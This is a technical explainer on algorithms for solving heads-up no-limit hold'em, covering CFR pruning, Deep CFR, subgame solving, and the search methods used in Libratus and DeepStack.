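A billion machines, each visiting a billion information sets per second since the Big Bang, would have made about 4 × 10^35 visits by now, or one for every 1.5 × 10^126 information sets in HUNL.

Missing those information sets matters even though most of them would almost never come up between two good players, because exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, who can choose exactly the bets that the sampling missed. At an information set the sampling has never visited, regret matching still gives every action equal probability. With such a strategy, Ben would respond to a raise to 300 by raising 99.99% of the time, by a random amount and regardless of his hand.

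The first two raises of a hand can have about 97 million combinations of sizes. With 169 starting hands, Anna has about 16 billion information sets at her next decision alone. A large cluster could visit all of these repeatedly, but each further raise multiplies the number.

Sampling also leaves the size of the final table unchanged. A program can create each entry only when it first reaches it, but a complete strategy for HUNL would still need all of them. Poker programs have therefore mostly used Monte Carlo CFR on abstractions, where the table fits in memory.

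### Skipping bad branches

Even without sampling, CFR can often skip part of the tree. If Anna's current strategy never raises to 7,301, Ben's regrets after that raise have weight zero in this iteration, so CFR doesn't need to update them. This *partial pruning* often removes over 90% of the work, but CFR still has to update Anna's own decisions after the raise, even if the raise has been terrible for her in every iteration so far.

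*Regret-based pruning* skips those as well. Brown and Sandholm, in *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games*, use the fact that regret matching doesn't play an action with negative regret as long as another action has positive regret, and that regret can only grow so fast. If *U* is the highest payoff the player could get after action *a*, and *L* the lowest payoff they could get at information set *I*, the algorithm can skip everything after *a* for at least

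$$\left\lfloor\frac{|R(I,a)|}{U-L}\right\rfloor$$

iterations. In HUNL, a player can win or lose at most 200 big blinds, so if the raise has a regret of −6,000, that regret needs at least 15 iterations to get back to zero. The actual pause is usually much longer, because CFR weights each change in regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent lead to that decision.

The algorithm eventually has to return to the skipped branch because the opponent's strategy keeps changing. If Ben starts folding too often to large raises, for example, the raise that Anna had given up on would become profitable. When the algorithm returns, it computes Anna's best response to Ben's average strategy over the skipped iterations and updates the regrets as if she had played that response in all of them, so one pass through the branch replaces many.

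If each player has negative regret for the actions leading to 90% of the tree, partial pruning leaves 10% to visit, while regret-based pruning leaves only 1%. Brown and Sandholm measured the actual savings on Leduc hold'em and on Leduc-5, a larger version with five bet sizes:

| Saving compared with partial pruning | Leduc | Leduc-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, speed of convergence | over 8 times | 12 times |
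| CFR, states visited per iteration | about 2 times fewer | about 7 times fewer |
| CFR+, speed of convergence | about 2 times | about 10 times |
| CFR+, states visited per iteration | about 2 times fewer | about 40 times fewer |

With plain CFR, convergence improved by more than the reduction in visited states alone would explain, because the best responses also lower the regrets. Brown and Sandholm expect larger games to benefit more if most of their actions are bad, but a game in which every action is part of the equilibrium would not benefit.

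Regret-based pruning doesn't save memory, since the algorithm needs the old regrets when it returns to a skipped action. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) introduced *best-response pruning*, which allows the algorithm to delete them. It skips an action if even perfect play afterwards, against the opponent's average strategy so far, would have earned less than the player has earned at that information set. The opponent's average strategy changes more slowly as the run goes on, so the algorithm can calculate how long this must remain true. When it returns to the action, it rebuilds the regrets from a new best response, as if the player had used that response from the first iteration.

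Brown and Sandholm proved that the algorithm eventually stops storing regrets for any action that is not a best response to some equilibrium. They also proved that *T* iterations visit at most

$$O\big(|S|\,T+|H|\ln T\big)$$

game states. *H* is the set of all game states, and *S* contains only those that the players can reach through best responses to equilibrium strategies. For a long run, the cost per iteration therefore depends mainly on *S*. The program can also drop the strategy sums for actions it has almost stopped using, at the cost of a small increase in exploitability. In the experiments, memory use fell by about half on Leduc and by a factor of seven on Leduc-5.

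The second term is the problem for HUNL, because *H* contains 6 × 10^164 game states. The early iterations also need as much memory as plain CFR. Brown and Sandholm suggest skipping these iterations by starting from the solution to an abstraction, but the algorithm still has to compute a best response inside a branch to prune it safely. Even a 40-fold saving is tiny compared with the factor of 10^147 between the sizes of HUNL and limit hold'em.

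Pruning also conflicts with some of the faster variants of CFR. Discounted CFR, for example, halves negative regrets in every iteration, so they don't become negative enough for pruning to skip an action for long. Brown and Sandholm therefore also tested a version that discounts negative regrets more gently.

### Adding actions during the run

CFR can also start with a small tree and expand it only where necessary. In *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, Brown and Sandholm begin with a few bet sizes and add others while CFR is running, without restarting it.

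Suppose CFR has run for 1,000 iterations in which Anna could only raise to 300 or go all-in, and the program now adds a raise to 700. It treats the new raise as if it had always been available and Anna had never used it. It must also fill in how Ben would have responded in those iterations. If his responses were random, Anna would have a huge regret for not raising to 700 and exploiting his mistakes. The program therefore runs CFR on a small auxiliary game to find good responses for Ben, and uses those instead. If Anna's regret for the new raise is still too high, the program gives all the earlier iterations less weight, which preserves CFR's guarantee but loses some of the progress made so far.

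To decide when to add an action, the program compares growth rates. The regret for an action that CFR controls grows roughly with √*T*, while the regret for a good action outside the abstraction grows with *T*, so a harmful omission becomes easier to detect over time. The program adds the action once the expected reduction in average regret outweighs the extra computation needed to traverse a larger tree. This eventually corrects any omission that would keep the strategy from reaching an equilibrium of the full game.

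Brown and Sandholm tested their method on a version of Leduc hold'em in which players can bet any fraction of the pot from 1% to 100%, so the full game is infinite. They compared it with fixed menus of two, three and five bet sizes. Their best version was less exploitable than all three at every stage of the run, and it kept improving after the fixed menus had levelled off.

The guarantee doesn't limit how many actions the program may have to add before the strategy is good. In HUNL, the tree could become too large for any computer's memory long before then. Estimating the regret of a missing action also requires a strategy for the opponent after that action and a best response to that strategy. Both are hard to compute when the missing branch is enormous.

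### How many bets does an equilibrium need?

An equilibrium strategy can do without most of the legal bets. Suppose Anna has an equilibrium strategy that uses thousands of different raises at her first decision. She could change how often she uses each option by multiplying its probability by some factor, the same for all her hands, and leave her later play unchanged. The new strategy is just as good if it meets two conditions:

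- For each of her hands, the probabilities still add up to 1.
- For each of Ben's hands, the most he can earn against her stays the same.

Merging suits leaves 169 equations of each kind, or 338 in total. The equations are linear in the factors, and any set of linear equations with a non-negative solution has one with at most as many positive variables as equations. Anna therefore has an equilibrium strategy that uses at most 338 of her 19,803 options. In 2014, Schmid, Moravčík and Hladík published bounds on the number of actions an equilibrium needs, and Brown and Sandholm cite their work as a reason pruning could save so much memory in large games.

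Anna can't tell from the argument which options she needs. The argument also applies only to her own bets. She still needs a good response to every bet Ben could make, including those he would never make in equilibrium.

### Certificates for an unexplored game

A program can sometimes prove that a strategy is close to an equilibrium without exploring the whole game. Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm developed this idea in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020). Their *certificate* consists of strategies for the explored part of the tree, together with upper and lower bounds on the payoffs everywhere else.

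To check a certificate, we calculate the most each player could gain by deviating, assuming the unexplored branches are as good as possible for the deviation and as bad as possible for the original strategy. If neither player could gain more than ε, the strategies are an ε-equilibrium of the full game, whatever the unexplored branches contain. The check takes time proportional to the size of the certificate. Zhang and Sandholm found very small certificates in several large games and even in infinite ones, but they also proved that some kinds of games have no small certificates.

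The difficulty in HUNL is that a deviating player can choose any legal bet. Suppose Anna's strategy in the certificate never raises to 7,301. When we check what Ben could gain by deviating, we can ignore that branch, because he cannot reach it while Anna keeps to her strategy. But when we check Anna's deviations, we have to assume that she might make the raise every time. Without further information, we can only bound her winnings by Ben's entire stack of 200 big blinds. The certificate must therefore contain a good response for Ben and show that Anna cannot gain much against it. The same applies to every other bet she could make, including those in later rounds.

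A certificate would be enormous unless better bounds are available. Even if one player bets once in each round and the other always calls, there are about 6 × 10^15 combinations of bet sizes. With 2.4 billion card combinations on the river, that makes about 1.5 × 10^25 information sets, a trillion times as many as in limit hold'em. Many branches could stay unexplored if someone proved that, for example, a player's response to a raise to 300 loses at most a tiny, known amount when used against a raise to 301. Nobody has found bounds like this that cover all the betting in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

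### Replacing the tables with a neural network

A neural network can estimate regrets for information sets that the program has never visited. If it has been trained on many situations after raises to 300 and 302, it can give a reasonable estimate for a raise to 301. It also needs far less memory than a table of regrets. *Deep CFR*, by Brown and colleagues, was the first method to do this successfully in large games.

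In each iteration, Deep CFR plays through part of the game several thousand times with external sampling. At every decision, a network takes the player's cards and the betting so far and predicts a regret for each action. Regret matching turns these predictions into a strategy. Each traversal records how much better or worse each action did than the strategy and adds these samples to a memory of up to 40 million entries per player. Once the memory is full, new samples replace old ones at random in a way that keeps every iteration fairly represented.

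The program then trains a new network from scratch on the samples from all iterations so far. It minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[t\sum_a\big(\tilde r^{\,t}(I,a)-V(I,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\tilde r^{\,t}$ is a sample from iteration *t* and *V* is the network's prediction. The factor *t* gives later iterations more weight.

A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the samples instead of their sum, but this doesn't change the strategy because regret matching depends only on the proportions. For Ben's queens, the regrets were −1.5, 0 and 1.5 in the first iteration and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. With equal weights, the averages are −1.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which give the same probabilities as before, 0.4 for calling and 0.6 for raising. At the end of the run, a second network learns the average strategy from stored samples of each iteration's strategy.

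Brown and colleagues proved that with a large enough memory, the average regret eventually falls, with high probability, to at most

$$4\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{|A|\,\Delta\,\epsilon_{\mathcal L}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ measures how far the network's training error is above the lowest possible error. Unlike the bound for plain CFR, this does not go to zero with more iterations. It also grows with the number of information sets, so for HUNL it would be useful only if $\epsilon_{\mathcal L}$ were below 10^−300. Any case for using Deep CFR on such a game therefore has to rest on experiments.

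The main Deep CFR experiment used *flop hold'em*, a limit game that ends after the second betting round and has over 10^12 nodes and over 10^9 information sets. The network had 98,948 parameters, or about one for every 10,000 information sets. Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb/g, counting both players together, which was about as good as an abstraction with 3.6 million card-and-betting groups. Neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method in which networks learn to respond to the opponent's average strategy, reached 47 mbb/g.

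Fewer traversals per iteration slowed learning but led to the same final exploitability. Training the network for fewer steps made the final result worse, as the theory predicts. When the program kept training a single network instead of starting a new one each iteration, the final exploitability was about 50% higher. Brown and colleagues suspect that a network trained for one strategy gets stuck when the target changes.

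They also tried Deep CFR on limit hold'em. There they didn't measure exploitability, but played matches against neural fictitious self-play and against strategies from three abstractions:

| Opponent | Deep CFR's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Neural fictitious self-play | +43 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 3.3 million groups | +6 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 33 million groups | −6 ± 2 |
| Abstraction with 330 million groups | −11 ± 2 |

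Both games have at most three actions per decision. Brown and colleagues note that external sampling may be impractical with very many actions, and that larger games will probably need better sampling and lower variance.

### Deep CFR's successors

Later methods mostly use outcome sampling, with techniques to control its variance. DREAM (2020) uses another network to learn a baseline. ESCHER (2023) uses learned values directly rather than as a baseline, so it doesn't have to divide by small sampling probabilities, but it needs accurate values and a lot of training time.

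Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, adapted the approach to the faster variants of CFR. Deep CFR can't easily imitate CFR+, because CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each iteration, and an average over all past samples doesn't show when that should have happened. Xu and colleagues instead train each network on the output of the previous one. The target for iteration *t* is

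$$\max\{0,R^{t-1}(I,a)\}\,\frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha+1}+\bar r^{\,t}(I,a),$$

where $R^{t-1}$ is the previous network's prediction and $\bar r^{\,t}$ is a new sample, with a baseline to reduce its variance. The program can then delete the samples from earlier iterations. A second version also predicts the next update, as predictive CFR+ does.

On most of eight small test games, the two versions reached low exploitability faster than DREAM and a version of Deep CFR with outcome sampling. In flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues measured average winnings against five simple programs with fixed rules. Their methods won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. These results don't show how the methods would do against an opponent who looks for their weaknesses.

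Adding safeguards to a neural version of Monte Carlo CFR doesn't always help. El Jaafari tested several, such as more random exploration and slower updates of the training targets. On Kuhn poker, exploitability was 0.172 with all of them, 0.156 with none and 0.063 with the best selection. The best selection also beat the full set on Leduc. El Jaafari concludes that the right choice depends on the size of the game, but tested only these two toy games.

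### Self-play without CFR

*Policy-gradient* methods do not store regrets. A network plays hands against itself, and after each hand the program makes actions that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Each iteration requires only enough computation to play its hands, and only the network has to be stored.

In a game with hidden information, however, such learning can go in circles. If one player in rock-paper-scissors plays too much rock, the other learns to play paper, which makes scissors attractive, and so on. CFR deals with this by averaging the strategies, which is difficult with a network. Newer policy-gradient methods instead penalise strategies that are too predictable or change too quickly, so that the current strategy can converge.

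The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In tests by Xu and colleagues, two policy-gradient methods from 2018 came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker but did poorly in more complex games. However, in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph and colleagues (2025) computed exact exploitabilities in several larger games, including noughts and crosses with hidden moves. Over thousands of training runs, methods based on CFR or fictitious play did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods with well-chosen settings.

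Policy gradients are also easier to apply to HUNL's bet sizes. The 2026 program that learns to bet any fraction of the pot needs only a few outputs to describe its bets, whereas Deep CFR in its original form would need a separate output for each of the 19,803 options at the first decision. But training a network with policy gradients does not guarantee that its strategy will be near an equilibrium of HUNL.

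## Why can a poker program not simply look a few moves ahead, as in chess?

Chess, like HUNL, is far too large to search to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical game could unfold in about 10^120 ways, and that a machine examining one per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. Chess programs therefore look only a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. This method fails in poker even if every estimate is exact. Because of the hidden cards, a position has no single value, and a program cannot solve the rest of a hand without considering what the players could have done earlier.

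### How chess programs use a depth limit

Shannon proposed scoring a position mainly by its pieces: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, minus the same for the opponent's pieces. In *minimax* search, the program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Suppose White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to positions that score +1, −7 and −6 for White. White then plays the first move.

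Modern programs evaluate positions much better, but they still reduce each one to a single number. *Matilda* (2026) describes two leading chess engines, Stockfish and Lc0. Stockfish combines a deep search of this kind with a small neural network. Lc0, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero, explores the tree selectively through simulated games. AlphaZero's network estimates the result of a game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for the Stockfish of the time, and lost none of their 100 games.

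One number is enough to value a chess position because both players see the whole board. With perfect play, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, however the players reached it. A program that knew the result for every position would only need to look one move ahead. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple formula gives the exact result, and Shannon mentions a machine that used it to play perfectly.

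Programs can also solve positions separately and combine the results. Researchers solved checkers this way in 2007, although it has about 5 × 10^20 states, far more than limit hold'em.

### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of rock-paper-scissors to explain why this doesn't work with hidden information. A win or loss counts double if either player chose scissors. These are player 1's payoffs:

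| Player 1's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Against this strategy, player 1's three choices are worth

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{rock:}\quad & 0.4\cdot0+0.4\cdot(-1)+0.2\cdot2=0,\\
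\text{paper:}\quad & 0.4\cdot1+0.4\cdot0+0.2\cdot(-2)=0,\\
\text{scissors:}\quad & 0.4\cdot(-2)+0.4\cdot2+0.2\cdot0=0.
\end{aligned}$$

The game is effectively unchanged if player 1 moves first and player 2 replies without seeing the move, but its tree now has two levels. A search that stops after the first move finds three positions, each with an exact equilibrium value of 0. Every strategy for player 1 then looks equally good, so the search cannot identify the equilibrium probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

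If we ran CFR on this shortened tree, every regret would stay at zero, so regret matching would choose each action a third of the time. An opponent who always played rock would win an average of ⅓ of a point per game against that strategy. The search would assign the same value to always playing scissors, which could lose 2 points every game.

The zeros are correct only as long as player 2 keeps to the equilibrium strategy. A real opponent can adapt, and the values of the three positions then change:

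| Player 1's probabilities (rock, paper, scissors) | Player 2's best reply | Value of rock | Value of paper | Value of scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Rock | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Paper | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Scissors | 2 | −2 | 0 |

In poker, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it, as Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. In chess, a winning move wins however often the player makes it.

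Bluffing in poker works the same way. Suppose Anna bets 600 chips into a pot of 600 on the river, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. If fewer than a third of her bets are bluffs, Ben should always fold, and each bluff wins 600 chips. If more than a third are bluffs, he should always call, and each bluff loses 600. In equilibrium exactly a third of her bets are bluffs and Ben calls half the time, so a bluff is worth 0, the same as giving up. A search given only this value of 0 can't calculate how often Anna should bluff.

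In practice, giving each position a single value weakens play less than these examples suggest. Brown, Sandholm and Amos tested three versions of their HUNL program against Baby Tartanian8, an earlier top program. The version that did no search during play lost by 57 ± 13 mbb/g. The version that used a depth-limited search with one value per position lost by 10 ± 8 mbb/g. The version whose search allowed for several ways the opponent might continue won by 6 ± 5 mbb/g.

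### Why not guess the hidden cards?

A program could also deal the opponent a random hand, search the game as if all cards were face up, and average the results over many deals. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a search method for games with hidden information, names two problems with this approach.

One is *strategy fusion*, where the program can choose a different action in each deal, although in the real game it could not tell those deals apart. Suppose Ben has his queens again and faces a bet of 600 into a pot of 600 from Anna, who is equally likely to have aces or jacks. With the cards face up, he folds against the aces and wins 1,200 chips by calling against the jacks, an average of 600. In the real game he doesn't know which hand she has, so his best option is to call every time, for an average of 300. This kind of search would also assign no value to bluffing, since a bluff never works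 when the opponent can see the cards.

The other problem is *non-locality*. Opponents know their own cards and steer play towards situations that favour them. The cards they are likely to hold at a given point therefore depend on the choices they had elsewhere in the tree, and a search of only the remaining play ignores those choices.

A newer method builds one tree for all the deals and makes a single decision per information set, which reduces strategy fusion. However, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) note in *Student of Games* is still not sound for games with hidden information. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) describes how an algorithm can be highly exploitable even when its probabilities at every decision belong to some equilibrium, because different decisions may follow different equilibria. Experiments in two small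 games confirmed this for an existing search algorithm.

### Solving a subgame against an assumed range

A program that can search to the end of the hand doesn't need to estimate any values, but it can still go wrong if it solves the remaining subgame in isolation. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game they call Coin Toss.

Player 1 flips a coin and looks at it in secret. They can then sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads and losing $0.50 if it landed tails, or play on. If they play on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives player 1 $1 and is never a good idea.

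If player 2 guesses heads with probability *q*, playing on is worth 1 − 2*q* to player 1 with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. Player 2's best choice is *q* = ¼. Playing on is then worth $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so player 1 averages $0. Player 2 cannot lower this average, because player 1 can always sell.

If we swap the two selling prices, the best choice becomes *q* = ¾. The guessing subgame has not changed, but player 2 has to play it differently because player 1 has different options outside it. In poker, these options are the other actions the opponent could have taken earlier in the hand, such as folding or betting a different amount.

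*Unsafe subgame solving* ignores those options. It assumes that both players have followed some known strategy so far, works out their ranges and finds the best play against them. Suppose a rough solution of Coin Toss has player 1 playing on with ¾ of heads and ½ of tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. When player 1 plays on, the coin is then heads with probability

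$$\frac{3/4}{3/4+1/2}=0.6.$$

Against this fixed range, player 2's best reply is to guess heads every time. But player 1 can respond by selling every heads and playing on with every tails:

| Player 2's strategy | Player 1's best result with heads | Player 1's best result with tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (*q* = ¼) | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Rough solution | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
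| Unsafe solving (always heads) | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.75 |

The new strategy no longer forfeits, which was an obvious mistake, and yet its exploitability has risen from $0.50 to $0.75.

A more accurate range would not solve the problem. In any equilibrium of Coin Toss, player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails, so the correct range is half heads. Every guess is equally good against that range, so a solver could again return "always heads". Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, make the same point with rock-paper-scissors. If player 2 assumes that player 1 chooses each action a third of the time, "always rock" is an optimal solution to the subgame, but it always loses to paper.

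### How much harm does unsafe solving do?

In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) compared unsafe and safe methods of re-solving part of a game in Leduc hold'em. They started with an almost exact equilibrium, kept its strategy for the first betting round and solved the second round again. With an unsafe method, the exploitability of the combined strategy settled at about 0.080 chips per hand, however long the solver ran. With a safe method, exploitability kept falling towards zero.

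They also tried to improve a weaker strategy from an abstraction, which was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Unsafe solving left its exploitability at 0.39, while the safe method reduced it to between 0.23 and 0.29. But against the original strategy, the unsafe version won slightly more, by about 0.004 chips per hand. Unsafe solving works well against an opponent who has the assumed range.

The results in larger games are mixed. Brown and Sandholm tested unsafe solving on nine abstractions of shortened no-limit hold'em games. It reduced exploitability in eight of them, in one case from 284 to 66 mbb/g. In the ninth, exploitability rose from 41 to 397 mbb/g.

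Ganzfried and Sandholm offer a partial explanation. If the opponent can punish every bad strategy with moves inside the subgame, the solver will avoid those strategies. In Coin Toss and rock-paper-scissors, player 1 has no moves left in the subgame, so the solver's calculation doesn't penalise bad strategies. A poker player usually has more decisions to come. Ganzfried and Sandholm used unsafe solving on the river in HUNL, and it improved their program's results against the strongest entrants from the 2013 competition. But unsafe solving has no general guarantee, and a program can't easily predict when it will fail.

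### What a sound search has to keep track of

A position has a single value again if its description includes the probabilities of the hidden choices. In the double-stakes game, let *r*, *p* and *s* be player 1's probabilities for rock, paper and scissors. If player 2 makes the best reply, player 1 earns

$$V(r,p,s)=\min\{\,p-2s,\;\;2s-r,\;\;2r-2p\,\}.$$

The three terms are player 1's average results against rock, paper and scissors. Their sum, weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, is always 0, so the smallest term is never above 0. It is 0 only when all three are, which requires *r* = *p* = 2*s*, or probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A search that stops after the first move can therefore find the equilibrium if it uses this function instead of three fixed numbers.

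The corresponding description in poker is the *public belief state*, which consists of the public state and both players' ranges. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues show that each public belief state has a unique value in a two-player zero-sum game. But CFR needs a separate value for every hand a player might hold. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) prove in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that public information provides enough context to compute these values, and that less context is not sufficient in general.

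These values also make the search slower. A minimax search evaluates each position at the depth limit once. CFR changes the ranges in every iteration, so, as Moravčík and colleagues explain, the program has to evaluate those positions again each time.

At the start of a subgame, a program can protect itself by limiting what the opponent can gain, instead of trusting an assumed range. In Coin Toss, player 2 could require that playing on is never worth more to player 1 than selling. This gives one condition for each side of the coin:

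$$1-2q\le0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2q-1\le-0.5.$$

The first requires *q* to be at least ¼ and the second requires it to be at most ¼, so together they give the equilibrium strategy.

Burch and colleagues proved a general version of this for subgames. A new strategy cannot increase exploitability in the full game if it leaves the opponent no better off with any hand than the old one did, assuming the opponent plays perfectly from then on. A poker program therefore needs to track the probability of each hand it could hold and a limit on the value of each hand the opponent could hold. It can compute both from its own solutions, without knowing how the opponent plays.

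## How does depth-limited search work in poker?

Each time it has to act, a depth-limited poker program solves a small piece of the game that begins in the middle of a hand and usually stops before the end. A method called *safe re-solving* is used to start in the middle. Libratus relied on it but always solved through to the end of the hand. DeepStack, Modicum and ReBeL each use a different method to stop early.

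### Safe re-solving

Burch and colleagues consider a new strategy for a subgame safe if no opposing hand can earn more against it than against the old strategy. CFR cannot impose this condition directly, so they built it into the game. At the start of the subgame, the opponent looks at their hand and chooses either to play on or to stop and take a fixed payoff. The payoff is what that hand could earn in the subgame against the program's old strategy. The program's own hand is drawn from its range, which it can work out from how it has played.

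Researchers call this modified subgame a *gadget game*, and CFR can solve it like any other game. If the new strategy lets the opponent win more than the fixed payoff with some hand, the opponent plays on with that hand, and CFR adjusts the strategy in later iterations. A safe solution always exists, because the program could keep its old strategy.

In Coin Toss, player 1 either sells the coin or lets player 2 guess which side it landed on. The rough solution had player 2 guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter of the time and forfeit otherwise. Against that strategy, playing on is worth $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails, so these are the fixed payoffs. If player 2 now guesses heads with probability *q* and never forfeits, the new strategy is safe when

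$$1-2q\le0\qquad\text{and}\qquad2q-1\le0.5,$$

which means any *q* from ½ to ¾. Always guessing heads, the answer that unsafe solving gave, no longer qualifies.

The equilibrium, *q* = ¼, doesn't qualify either, because it would make playing on with heads worth $0.50, which is more than the fixed payoff of $0. This limit is stricter than necessary. A player with heads can already get $0.50 by selling, so playing on for $0 would be a mistake that costs them $0.50. Brown and Sandholm therefore raise each hand's fixed payoff by the size of the mistake the opponent must have made to arrive with it. They also choose the strategy with the largest *minimum margin*, where a hand's margin is its fixed payoff minus what it can earn by playing on.

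| Method | Chance of guessing heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Rough solution | ½, with some forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | $0.75 |
| Safe re-solving, no forfeits | anything from ½ to ¾ | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Largest minimum margin | ⅝ | $0.375 |
| Largest minimum margin, raised payoffs | ½ | $0.25 |

### Libratus: a precomputed strategy with exact endings

*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how Libratus computed a strategy, called the *blueprint*, for an abstraction of the whole game before the match. The abstraction keeps all hands separate before and on the flop, except those that differ only by equivalent suits. It then groups the 55 million possible hands on the turn into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million. Libratus computed the blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, and skipping unpromising actions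 made the algorithm about three times faster.

Libratus normally follows the blueprint for the first two betting rounds. It rounds the opponent's bets to sizes in the abstraction, which has many sizes at this stage to keep the error small. On the turn, or earlier if no further bets are possible, it solves the rest of the hand with CFR+, without grouping any cards. From then on, it uses the blueprint only to estimate the fixed payoffs.

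Libratus also solves a new subgame whenever the opponent makes a bet that is not in its abstraction. If Anna bets 437 chips on the river and the program had considered only 300 and 600, it builds a subgame that starts after a bet of 437. The fixed payoff for each of her hands is the most that hand could have earned with any action the program had considered. If the solution keeps every hand from earning more than its fixed payoff, Anna gains nothing by choosing an unusual size. In tests on small poker games, this *nested solving* was less than a tenth as exploitable as the best method of translating bets.

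The fixed payoffs are estimates because the blueprint is approximate. If each estimate is within Δ of the correct value, the final strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the solved subgames. Earlier methods instead used upper limits on the opponent's values. These limits guarantee a result no worse than the blueprint but tend to produce overcautious play.

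In practice, Libratus used unsafe solving the first time a hand reached the turn. Unsafe solving needs less precomputed information and often performs well. According to Brown, Sandholm and Amos, the blueprint took millions of core hours and terabytes of memory to compute. Libratus needed it because solving from the flop to the end of the hand would have taken too long during play.

### DeepStack: solving again at every decision

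DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, uses *continual re-solving* instead of a blueprint. Each time it must act, it solves a gadget game that starts from the current situation, picks an action from the resulting strategy, and then discards that strategy. Between decisions, it stores only two lists of numbers: its own range and, for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on what the opponent may earn with that hand.

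| Event | DeepStack's range | Limits on the opponent's hands |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack acts | Reweight each hand by how often it takes this action | Use the values just computed for this action |
| New public cards | Remove hands that are now impossible | Use the values computed for these cards |
| Opponent acts | No change | No change |

DeepStack can keep the same limits on the opponent's values after the opponent acts. Suppose the last solution gave Ben's queens a value of 150 chips just before he acts. That is the value of his best action, so no action should earn him more. If he bets 437 chips, DeepStack can solve the subgame after this bet with 150 as the limit for his queens. It does not need to translate his bet, even though its last solution never considered a bet of 437.

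DeepStack doesn't need to be given Ben's range either. In the gadget game, Ben starts with a random hand and decides whether to keep playing. The hands that are worth playing make up his range, and CFR finds them as it runs. This can take many iterations, so on the first action of each betting round DeepStack starts from an estimate of his range.

DeepStack limits the depth of its search because continual re-solving alone would still require solving the whole game at the first decision of a hand. Before the flop and on the flop, it searches only to the end of the current betting round, and a neural network estimates the counterfactual values for the start of the next round. On the turn and river, it solves to the end of the hand, although it groups hands into buckets for river play when it searches from the turn.

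### The value network

The network takes the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges as input. It outputs a counterfactual value, as a fraction of the pot, for every hand that either player might hold. DeepStack runs the network in every iteration of CFR, with the latest ranges.

DeepStack condenses each player's range into probabilities for 1,000 buckets of similar hands. Together with the pot size, this makes 2,001 input numbers, which pass through seven layers of 500 units. A final step makes one player's gain equal the other's loss. If the values imply that Anna wins 0.30 pots on average and Ben loses 0.26, the total is 0.04 when it should be zero. The program subtracts 0.02 from each player's values, so Anna's gain and Ben's loss are both 0.28.

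Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards. They generated 10 million random situations on the turn and solved each to the end of the hand with CFR+, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-ins. This took more than 175 years of processor time across 6,144 cores. They trained the turn network on these solutions and used its values at the depth limit to solve one million situations on the flop, which took half a year of GPU time. A third network estimates the average value over all 22,100 possible flops, to speed up the early iterations of a pre-flop search.

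The training situations had to include unusual ranges because CFR produces many of them before it converges. To generate a range, the program sorts the hands by strength, splits them into a weaker and a stronger half, and divides the probability between the halves at random. It repeats this within each half until it reaches single hands. Some of the resulting ranges are mostly strong hands, some are mostly weak, and some are mixed.

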